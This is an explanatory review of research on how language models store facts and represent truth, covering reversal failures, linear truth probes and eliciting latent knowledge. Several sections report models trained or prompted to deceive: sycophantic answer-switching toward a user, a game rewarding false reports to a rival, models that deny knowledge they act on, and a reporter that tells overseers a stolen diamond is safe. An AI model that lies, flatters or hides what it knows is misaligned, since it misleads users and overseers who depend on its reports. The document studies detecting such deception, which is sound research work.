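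Larger models show a similar gap. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score half the time, but accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues also asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly song chart. The models were better at rejecting another song from the top ten than one that had held the same rank a week earlier or later. Developers who correct a fact in a model and then test it only by asking for the answer could therefore miss that the model still accepts the old answer.

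### Articles, questions and long answers

The format of the training text matters as well as the format of the question. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events that occurred after its original training data ended. The model then answered only 11% of exam-style questions about them correctly. To find out why, they trained nearly 700 more models on facts written as articles, question-and-answer pairs, conversations or reasoning problems, with about the same amount of text per fact.

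Models generally did best when the test resembled the training format, but models trained on question-and-answer pairs were better at filling in a blank in a Wikipedia-style article than models trained on such articles. Training on articles did not give models a similar advantage on questions.

If a model stored facts separately for each format, training on articles should have worked best for completing articles. The asymmetry fits better with Jang and colleagues' distinction between storing a fact and retrieving it, because question-and-answer pairs give a model practice at producing facts on request and articles give it little.

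Even after this practice, models that could state a new fact when asked directly were generally poor at using it as a step in their reasoning, so the fact was at best a partial belief. Training on reasoning problems helped only somewhat.

The length of an answer can also affect recall. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) put 3,000 questions to 16 models, first one at a time and then in groups of five. For roughly a quarter of the facts, a model was right in one format and wrong in the other, and the long answer was usually the wrong one. Accuracy within the long answers fell from 51% on the first fact requested to 30% on the fifth, although the later questions may have been harder.

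The model used more similar internal components to produce the two answers when both were right or both were wrong than when only one was right. The degree of similarity predicted with up to 78% accuracy whether the answers would match in this way. This result links inconsistent answers to differences in how the model processes the two requests, but a model could process them differently and still use one stored fact.

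### The reversal curse

In the best-known failure of this kind, a model learns a fact in one order and often fails to recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest version gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked who fit a description, but almost never gave the right description when asked who the person was. When the training statements put the name first, prompting with the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one. The models could reverse a statement that was in their context, so the problem was specific to facts learned in training. GPT-4 had a similar difficulty with real people. It named celebrities' parents 79% of the time, but identified the celebrity from the parent only 33% of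 the time.

The gap is smaller in later models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Letting it reason first reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

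The banana circuit suggests a different explanation. A multiple-choice question about which band first played at the Boardwalk club includes "Oasis" among the options. A model that links Oasis to the club, but not the club to Oasis, can start from that option and check that it matches the question. Haiku's method for multiple choice is at least compatible with this. When Kamath and colleagues asked it when World War II ended, a "correct answer" feature was active on the option "1945", and moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice. Reasoning could help for the same reason, if the model generates candidates and then checks each one. So a model can pass a reverse multiple-choice test without storing the fact in both directions.

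Changes to training can reduce the reversal curse, but they may do so by adding a second record of each fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested methods that hide words in a sentence and train the model to restore them. These methods raised accuracy on reverse questions from near zero to between 17% and 100%, depending on the method and the dataset. Accuracy fell back to zero if training never required the model to predict the answer to the reverse question.

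The activations for a fact and its reverse also remained far apart, and linear probes showed no distinctive step leading from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as a sign that the model stores the two as separate entries. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive. They measured the activations where the model was about to produce different words, and a single shared entry could look different there too. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, are more optimistic that models can learn reversal as a general rule. Their change to the training data raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%.

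If Coda-Forno and colleagues are right, anyone correcting a fact in such a model would have to change it in two places. Teaching the model that Uriah Hawthorne did not compose "Abyssal Melodies" might change what it says about him, yet it might still name him when asked who composed the piece.

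## Probes for truth across different kinds of statement

The experiments on languages and question formats mostly tested whether a model can retrieve a fact. The shared probe tests whether the same internal signal marks a claim as true, whatever its subject, when the model is given that claim. These claims can be as different as "a triangle has three sides", "Peter Pan can fly" and "this reply flatters the user at the expense of accuracy". A program that predicts text has no obvious need for one signal that covers them all.

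### Why predicting text would produce a truth direction

Nothing in the training text labels a sentence as true or false. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) starts from Andreas's picture of a corpus whose authors hold different beliefs. No author is right about everything, so imitating any one of them would not give a model a general notion of truth. But authors who are reliable on different subjects may share features, such as a formal style. Joshi and colleagues call such a group of authors a truthful persona. A model that recognizes this persona can predict that an author who is right about vaccines will probably be right about the climate.

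They tested the idea on small transformers trained on invented arithmetic. Each operator had a "true" meaning and a "false" one, and each named agent mostly used one of the two for a given operator. In one corpus, some agents were truthful about every operator. In another, each agent was truthful about a different subset. The researchers then introduced a new agent who used the true meaning of three operators, and tested the model's predictions for a fourth. The model favored the true result if its corpus included agents who were truthful about every operator. Otherwise it could favor the false result, because the known agent most like the new one used the false meaning of the fourth operator.

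However, the meaning that counted as true was chosen at random, so the network learned to tell the two groups apart but could not learn which was right. If real models work like this, their truth direction tracks what reliable-looking authors tend to say. Linear probes applied just before the network answered could recover the true result 92–100% of the time and the false one 79–96% of the time, whichever agent was speaking, but they did much worse on the result of an unrelated operation. The network seems to have computed both results and selected one according to the agent, which is closer to one store with a selector than to a separate store for each agent.

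The evidence from a full-size model is mixed. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on correct answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Its truthfulness on unrelated questions from the same collection rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers lowered it to 10%. But "no" is often the right answer in that collection, and on a separate set of misconceptions, training on correct answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, a difference well within the margin of error.

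In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation that doesn't require a shared style, which is that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that registers the first claim as false can better predict the second. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is indirect support at best, because the label records that the article presents an event as not having happened, and a report that a strike did not take place may be true.

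Their toy experiment is more convincing. Each training example states two facts, such as a capital and a nationality. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that has memorized the facts can use the first to judge whether to rely on its memory for the second. If there are very many possible answers, doing so saves this many bits on the second one:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

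The saving is 1 bit when half the pairs are false, but only 0.08 bits when 1% are. The smaller saving was still enough for a one-layer transformer to develop a truth direction. The transformer memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and the direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. When every pair was true, no direction appeared. The network produces the signal by comparing the answer it memorized with the answer in its input, much like the comparison Kamath and colleagues found in Haiku's attention heads.

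Ravfogel and colleagues trained their natural-language models on one relation at a time, so their result does not explain why statements about birthplaces and arithmetic would share a direction. On either account, a shared signal helps prediction only for kinds of truth that tend to occur together in text. Someone who is accurate about chromosomes is probably accurate about triangles too, but accuracy on either subject has much less to do with whether an assistant gives in to a user who claims to have a PhD.

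### Five types of truth and two types of lie

The most systematic test is Ying and colleagues' work on the truthfulness spectrum. They wrote or adapted five types of statement and gave them to Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model from Meta, as if each were the Assistant's own reply.

| Type | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
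| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is "not wrong" | It is "wrong" |

They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model multiple-choice science questions to get its usual answers. They then repeated the questions with a short biography of an expert user who favored a particular option. A reply counted as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. The comparison cases had the same question and biography, but the user favored the model's original answer and the model kept it. Llama switched to the user's answer only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it had been confident in its original answer.

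For the other set, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects falsehoods, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. They call this set expectation-inverted.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five ordinary types also worked well on the other four, but scored about 0.55 on the two sets of lies, barely above chance. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. A single probe trained on all the sets did about as well on each as the best specialized probe.

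The scores for the expectation-inverted set depend on the choice to label true statements as lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked only literal truth would score near 0, and a probe that tracked only whether a reply did what the user expected would score near 1. Ordinary truth probes scored 0.55, so they probably pick up some of both. The score of 0.28 in the other direction suggests that the probe trained on inverted labels had partly learned literal truth with the sign flipped.

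### Why a failed transfer is weak evidence

Probes that fail on sycophantic lies may have missed a general truth direction, as Ying and colleagues warn, so their failure does not show that the model represents truth separately for such lies. Suppose one direction marks truth for every kind of statement, and a second also marks it for plain facts. The two always agree on plain facts, so training on those facts does not separate them, and the probe will use both. If the second direction is reversed for sycophantic replies, the two contributions cancel and the probe scores at chance, although the first direction alone would have worked.

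Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reports an extreme case. A prompt gave Gemma-2-9B a secret value of 0 or 1, and training rewarded the model for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with the ally, the true value and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either. Such a probe scored 0.006 on conversations with the rival, while one trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The successful probe may have found only a copy of the value given in the prompt, but the experiment shows that a probe can score far below 0.5 even when the truth is fully readable from the activations.

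A probe trained jointly on several kinds of statement can succeed even if the model has no general truth signal. For example, truth about geography might move the activations along one axis, to (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and truth about fiction might move them along another, to (0, 1) or (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) would then classify both subjects perfectly, although it is only the sum of two unrelated signals. The joint probe's success therefore shows that one direction can sort all these statements, but not that the model has a single feature for truth. A stricter test would leave one kind of lie out of the training data and check whether the joint probe still detected it.

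### Comparing probes by the directions that matter

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between them, and some have taken cosines near zero as evidence that models have many notions of truth. Ying and colleagues show that this measure can be badly misleading. They use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance of the test data, which measures how much the activations vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. For example, suppose a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1), and the two dimensions are uncorrelated with variances of 100 and 1. The ordinary cosine is 0, because 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. With the weighting, the numerator is 100 − 1 = 99 and each square root in the denominator is √101, so the similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98.

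The weighted figure is the useful one here. Suppose two probes score a point (x, y) as x + y and x − y. If x typically varies by about 10 and y by about 1, the two scores are nearly the same for most points. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but the statements vary appreciably along fewer than 100 of them, so two probes can differ in thousands of dimensions and still classify the statements the same way.

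Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity between a probe trained on one dataset and a probe trained on the other accounted for 98% of the variation in how well the first probe worked on the second dataset (R² = 0.98). Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%. The cosine was near zero between the probes for definitional and empirical truth, where transfer reached 0.99, but also between the probes for sycophancy and definitional truth, where transfer was 0.60.

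The near-perfect fit is less of a discovery about truth than it may seem, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on that kind of data and sorts it almost perfectly, so any probe with strongly correlated scores must sort the data well too. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) prove that the relation should be nearly linear when the classes are balanced and the scores within each class follow a bell curve. They also found this relation in tasks unrelated to truth, such as classifying gender. The measure corrects a faulty argument for many truths, but developers can't use it to detect a new kind of lie, because computing it requires labeled examples of that lie.

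### Removing directions and pushing along them

Ying and colleagues tested whether general and specific truth directions coexist by removing directions one at a time. They trained a probe on all the datasets, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this. The first direction separated true from false statements in every dataset with at least 85% accuracy, and several later ones also worked on every dataset. After deleting these and the directions common to groups of datasets, they trained probes on single datasets. Those probes did well on their own kind of statement but fell to near chance on most others.

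In a second experiment, the researchers erased everything that a linear probe could use to recognize one type of truth, then retrained probes on the other types. Each new probe still worked perfectly on the type it was trained on, but sometimes failed on the other remaining types, depending on which type had been erased. The results are best explained by most truth directions each serving three to six kinds of statement, with few serving all of them or only one.

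Some of the narrow directions may have little to do with truth. Gemini wrote most of the statements, and if it phrased false claims about fiction in a characteristic way, a probe could pick up the phrasing. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures this risk for Marks and Tegmark's older probes by training classifiers on the wording alone. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish translations, the wording classifiers scored 0.49 and the probes 0.97, so wording does not explain that transfer. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the wording classifiers scored 0.00 and the probe on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 0.07, which is roughly what a probe would score if it had learned only which words go with which numbers. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55.

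To see whether models use such directions, Ying and colleagues steered the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one domain raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, improving the odds by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. The specific directions worked mostly by making wrong answers less probable, and they had little effect on questions where the model initially favored the wrong answer.

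If "belief" requires a state that guides answers, the narrower directions are better candidates for beliefs than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, like (1, 1) in the example above, and that only the specific ones influence the output. But the effects are small, and the test favored directions for factual truth. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Steering on several kinds of questions would be a fairer comparison.

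### What happens to sycophancy in post-training

Ordinary truth probes detect sycophantic lies better in base models than in the chat models made from them. In the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophancy before post-training, and 0.62 and 0.59 afterwards. Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the probes were trained with a different setting. Ying and colleagues propose that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models flatter users more. The two changes occur together, but the experiment doesn't show that one causes the other.

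Pandey disputes the idea that sycophancy and factual error have separate mechanisms. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts recognized false statements with scores of 0.83 to 0.85 in three open models, but 0.61 in a fourth, the smallest. Pandey attributes the weaker results of Ying and colleagues to probes that learned task-specific features along with the shared signal.

The two experiments also use different labels. Pandey's probes use activations recorded before the model replies to predict whether the user's claim is wrong, while Ying and colleagues' probes predict whether the model's reply abandons its earlier answer. Both results could hold, because a model might mark the user's claim as false in the ordinary way and then produce a reply whose activations carry no such mark. In that case, a monitor would do better to read the activations at the end of the user's message than those of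 the answer. When Pandey trained models further to discourage sycophancy, it fell by 93% in one model and 46% in another, but the transfer of the probes was almost unchanged, so the signal for the user's error does not depend on whether the model acts on it.

### Layers, instructions and claims that need working out

Even for plain facts, the direction depends on which layer is probed and how. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From the fourth layer on, the probes could separate true from false sentences almost perfectly when the sentences were affirmative, such as "The city of Paris is in France". But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards. At those layers, the model seems to represent whether Paris and France belong together without yet accounting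 for the word "not". By the middle layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated sentences.

Instructions in the prompt also affect truth directions. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular. The ordinary cosine they used may exaggerate the difference, but probes trained on bare statements also lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the question was present. The question could also make truth directions more general. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the statements were bare, but scored 0.96 when the prompt asked for an evaluation. A model has less need to compute whether a sum is correct when the prompt doesn't ask, so part of what a probe finds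 may exist only when the task requires a judgment.

Probes did worst on claims that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on the simple facts did poorly on such lists. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, although one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues found that the failure began at lists of three. Performance on arithmetic declined similarly as the number of operations grew.

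These failures may occur because the model has not clearly determined whether the statement is true by the end of the sentence, which would leave little for any probe to detect. They therefore don't necessarily mean that the model has a separate notion of truth for counting. The team did not check whether the models could answer the counting questions, and it tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, without letting them reason first.

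### Better models, more consistent directions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, report more favorable results and argue that the model matters more than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. A probe succeeds here if it scores above 0.5, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in the 70-billion-parameter version and all six in its chat version. The choice of layer may also have lowered the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Bao and colleagues used layer 12, where, according to Poulis and colleagues, the signal for truth is still about as strong as a signal that reverses under negation.

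Probes trained on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", exam and trivia questions, and questions about a passage in the prompt. In one test, the prompt opened with five worked examples, three of them with wrong answers. The probes still classified the final answer as true or false about as accurately as when all five examples were right. However, Ravfogel and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's probability for the correct completion of a statement was 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. The tasks and models differ, but together the results suggest that misleading context can change what a model is likely to write without changing how it internally represents the truth of a given answer. That would favor the integrated picture, at least for short prompts. These results don't show whether the same holds in long conversations.

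The probe gave a modest practical gain in accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers to trivia questions were right 55% of the time overall and 64% of the time when the probe accepted them.

Judging a model's own answers is harder than judging tidy statements, because wrong answers often differ from right ones in length or phrasing, and a probe can use those differences as shortcuts. To rule out these shortcuts, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes to predict whether that word was the right verdict. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with a right verdict and a wrong one, so neither the answer's style nor the added word could predict the result alone. Probes trained on one set of trivia questions scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68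 on a third, which asks about obscure people and things. These scores are low for a detector, but the models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters.

Small neural networks usually made better probes than linear classifiers, which suggests that a single direction captures only part of the signal. Bhandari and colleagues also compressed Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations to several smaller sizes, retraining the probe for each. With 64 dimensions, the probe kept 85% of its advantage over chance on the original trivia and 95% on the second set, but only 56% on the obscure questions. With 16 dimensions, it did no better than chance on the obscure questions but still worked on the other two sets, so testing it only on well-known facts would have missed this failure.

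## Models trained to give wrong answers when a name appears

People can train a truth probe only on questions whose answers they can check, though they need it most for the others. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each plan it could carry out, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Under one plan, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. To predict that video correctly, the system has to represent the tampering somehow, although nobody watching the video would notice it. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report facts like this one.

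### Translating or simulating

The obvious approach is to add a component, called a reporter, that answers questions using the system's internal state, and train it on cases simple enough for people to label. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator puts the system's own picture of the situation into human terms, so it answers that the diamond is gone. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video, so it answers that the diamond is safe. They give identical answers wherever people judge correctly, so nothing in the training data favors the translator. If people sometimes label cases wrongly, the data favor the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

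In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove versions of both points. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, any agent that earns the highest possible reward in every situation must be a simulator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another may still produce a simulator. The proof doesn't show how likely this is, and real training methods may favor some agents over others. Still, it gives developers a reason to examine a model's internals as well as its behavior.

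The problem is harder with language models because they have learned to simulate many people. A probe that classifies easy statements correctly may have found either the model's own record of the facts or what the character the model is simulating would say.

### Alice, Bob and three hypotheses

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether probes find the correct answer or the wrong one a model was trained to give. They used eight open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The training data gave the correct answer if the prompt contained the name "Alice", and followed a fixed, mistaken rule if it contained "Bob". For sums, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts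 659 as the sum of 214 and 345. He calls a product review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he decides by checking whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never".

The team then trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the model gives the correct answer, so a probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or the model's answer. In Bob's prompts, these differ on the questions where Alice and Bob disagree. On those questions, a probe that tracks the truth would have an AUROC of 1, and one that tracks Bob's answers would have an AUROC of 0.

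Before running the experiment, Mallen and colleagues considered three hypotheses:

- **Context-dependent knowledge.** What a character knows is present only when that character is. The model might have one signal for "the current character would say yes", or a separate signal for each character that is inactive when the character is absent.
- **Context-independent knowledge.** Every character's answers are present in every prompt, and the name determines which of them the model gives.
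- **The "chameleon" hypothesis.** Only the truth, or the view of some typical character, is present everywhere. The model adjusts it to fit whoever is speaking.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for the AUROC, measured against the correct answers on questions where the two disagree.

| Hypothesis | Trained on Alice, applied to Bob | Trained on Bob, applied to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent, one signal for the current character | Near 0 | Near 1 |
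| Context-dependent, a separate signal for each character | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Context-independent | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Chameleon | Near 1 | Not near 0, because Bob's answers are absent |

Context-dependent knowledge is a form of the context-bound picture, and the chameleon hypothesis is a form of the integrated one. Context-independent knowledge mixes the two, since the model has several sets of answers but all of them are available in any context.

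### What the probes found in Bob's prompts

In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts usually gave the correct answers in Bob's. Mallen and colleagues express this as the share of a gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is set by a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts, which had an average AUROC of 0.89. The floor is set by a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts but scored against the truth, which had an average AUROC of 0.53. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap, an AUROC of about 0.85.

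In a harder version, closer to the diamond problem, the team trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type of probe still recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79. Probes generally recovered more in more capable models.

These results count against context-dependent knowledge, but five of the 12 tasks are weak evidence. They involve arithmetic, and Bob's answer is always the correct result with its first digit changed. A model would naturally compute the correct result on the way to Bob's, so we should expect to find it in the activations. The stronger evidence comes from tasks where the model can answer as Bob without working out the truth. For example, it can give Bob's answer about a pair of sentences just by checking for a negation word, yet the best type of probe recovered 98% of the gap on that task and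 92% on the product reviews.

Probes trained on Bob's answers did not simply follow the model's output in Alice's prompts either, and Mallen and colleagues take the two results together as evidence for context-independent knowledge. However, Bob's rules often depend on plain features of the text, such as whether it contains "not", and a model probably represents those features no matter who is speaking. Finding them in Alice's prompts doesn't show that the model represents Bob's opinions there. Mallen and colleagues also think it implausible that activations can hold every character's knowledge at once. The chameleon hypothesis therefore remains a good candidate explanation for models that can play thousands of characters.

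It is also unclear whether the model uses the truth signal when it answers as Bob. When the team reversed the activations along the probes' directions in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best, Bob's answers changed relatively little. They suggest that the intervention may have been too disruptive for the later layers to respond normally. Probes can read the truth from the model's activations, but the signal is not clearly a belief until someone shows that it affects what the model does in Bob's prompts.

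### Why later layers give different readings

Probes found little information about the answer in early layers. In late layers, some of the probes trained on Alice's prompts switched to giving Bob's answers. The likely reason is that a model has to process the question before it can select a word, and its last layers mostly select that word. In Bob's prompts, those layers prepare Bob's answer, and a probe trained only on Alice's prompts may have learned to detect the upcoming word instead of the truth.

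The late layers still contain information about the correct answer. A probe trained on Bob's prompts with the correct answers as labels scored about 0.86 at the final layer, almost the same as in Alice's prompts. The probes trained on Alice's prompts failed in the late layers of Bob's because they had learned the wrong signal.

The layer also mattered in Jayabahu's game with an ally and a rival. The probes that ranked the rival's conversations backwards at the final layer ranked them perfectly at earlier layers. In another version of the game, two probes both classified the ally's conversations without error but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with the rival. Perfect results on cases that people can check therefore don't show whether a probe will work on other cases.

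Mallen and colleagues propose choosing the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over chance is at least 95% of its best across all layers. If the best AUROC on Alice's prompts is 0.90, the chosen layer is the earliest with an AUROC of at least 0.88 (0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40). The rule is practical because it needs no examples of the model being wrong. But the team proposed it after seeing that middle layers worked best in these same models, so its success on them is not an independent test.

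### A thin layer of error over intact knowledge?

The biggest doubt about these results is whether they apply to beliefs that form in pretraining. The quirky models had already learned arithmetic and the meaning of "not" when the researchers taught them Bob's mistakes, using a method called LoRA that changes a model very little. LoRA leaves each grid of weights W as it was and adds the product of two thin grids:

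new weights = W + B · A

Here B has only eight columns and A has only eight rows, so for a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition has about 65,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. The easiest way to fit Bob's answers may be to leave the existing computation alone and change its result near the end. By contrast, a model that learned a falsehood from thousands of like-minded authors may not contain a correct version at all.

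Some evidence supports this worry. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) repeated the fine-tuning with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models often learned to answer correctly before they learned to treat Bob differently, and on a few tasks they never picked up his errors. Ordinary post-training also seems to preserve simple truth signals. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a probe trained on the base version of Mistral-7B classified statements about cities as true or false with 95.8% accuracy when applied to the chat version, compared with 95.9% for a probe trained on the chat version itself.

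LoRA alone doesn't explain the results. When Mallen and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead, the best type of probe recovered 69% of the gap on the hard test, down from 76% for the same models with LoRA. Varying the wording of the prompts had a larger effect. In Mistral 7B, the average share recovered across all types of probe fell from 63% to 41%, but returned to 61% when every prompt ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct.

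But full fine-tuning starts from a model that already gives the right answers. A fair test would train a model from scratch on text by both characters. Joshi and colleagues came closest with an experiment on invented arithmetic, in which probes could recover both the true and the false result whichever agent was speaking. That matches the results from the quirky models, but Blum and colleagues' small networks, also trained from scratch, often stored facts separately for each language. The outcome probably depends on how much the contexts have in common and how early in training the model learns to distinguish them.

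### Newer tests with trained falsehoods

Follow-up work has mostly tested other uses of the quirky models. Mallen and colleagues had also trained a detector on activations from Alice's easy questions to flag activations that looked unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Johnston and colleagues suspected that such detectors were partly responding to the name, so they replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each. Detection became harder on most tasks, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. This criticism doesn't apply to the truth probes, because Alice's name was in all of their training prompts and so couldn't help them tell true from false.

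Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a fact while denying that they know it. One model, for example, writes replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender. The hidden fact clearly influences what the model does, which was not clear in the quirky experiments. Extracting the fact worked best when the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. Methods that read the model's internals also helped, but less.

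A model trained to say something false may also have stopped representing the truth. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes recent research finding that models fine-tuned to lie often do not hold the belief they deny. Detectors that use activations did much worse on new models whose beliefs the researchers had verified. We therefore can't assume that the correct answers found in Bob's prompts would also be found in other models or on other tasks.

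### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn human errors. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without any labels. The method gives the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It subtracts the average activation for each word, so that the probe doesn't just learn to tell the words apart. It then looks for a direction that converts the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that "Yes" is right and p⁻ that "No" is right, and that makes this quantity as small as possible:

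loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first part is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second part stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

On average across five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues opened the prompt with wrong answers, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy stayed above 80%. The wrong answers didn't mislead most of the other models, so this was thin evidence that the method works when a model's output is false. The method also doesn't identify which end of its direction means "true", so the researchers chose whichever gave the higher accuracy.

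Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever a question mentions an animal, and do the reverse otherwise. It would have zero loss, although it has nothing to do with truth. In practice, the method's findings therefore depend on which features are prominent in the activations.

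One such feature is another person's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues added a fictional expert's randomly chosen verdict to film reviews and applied the method to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes recovered the expert's verdict rather than the review's sentiment. The team notes that the probes may only have detected whether the expert's word matched the proposed answer. In a subtler version, the prompt described a character who dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the probes predicted the character's answers about companies, although all the probes were identical except for their random starting values.

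When plotted, the activations for the film reviews clustered by the expert's verdict and, less clearly, by the real sentiment. The activations therefore represented both, and the method picked the more prominent one. Adding more rules of logic may not solve this, because a simulated person's beliefs can be consistent too. If a model had only a few truth-like features, researchers could list them all and identify the model's own, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt there are so few, because the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people are all useful for predicting text on the internet.

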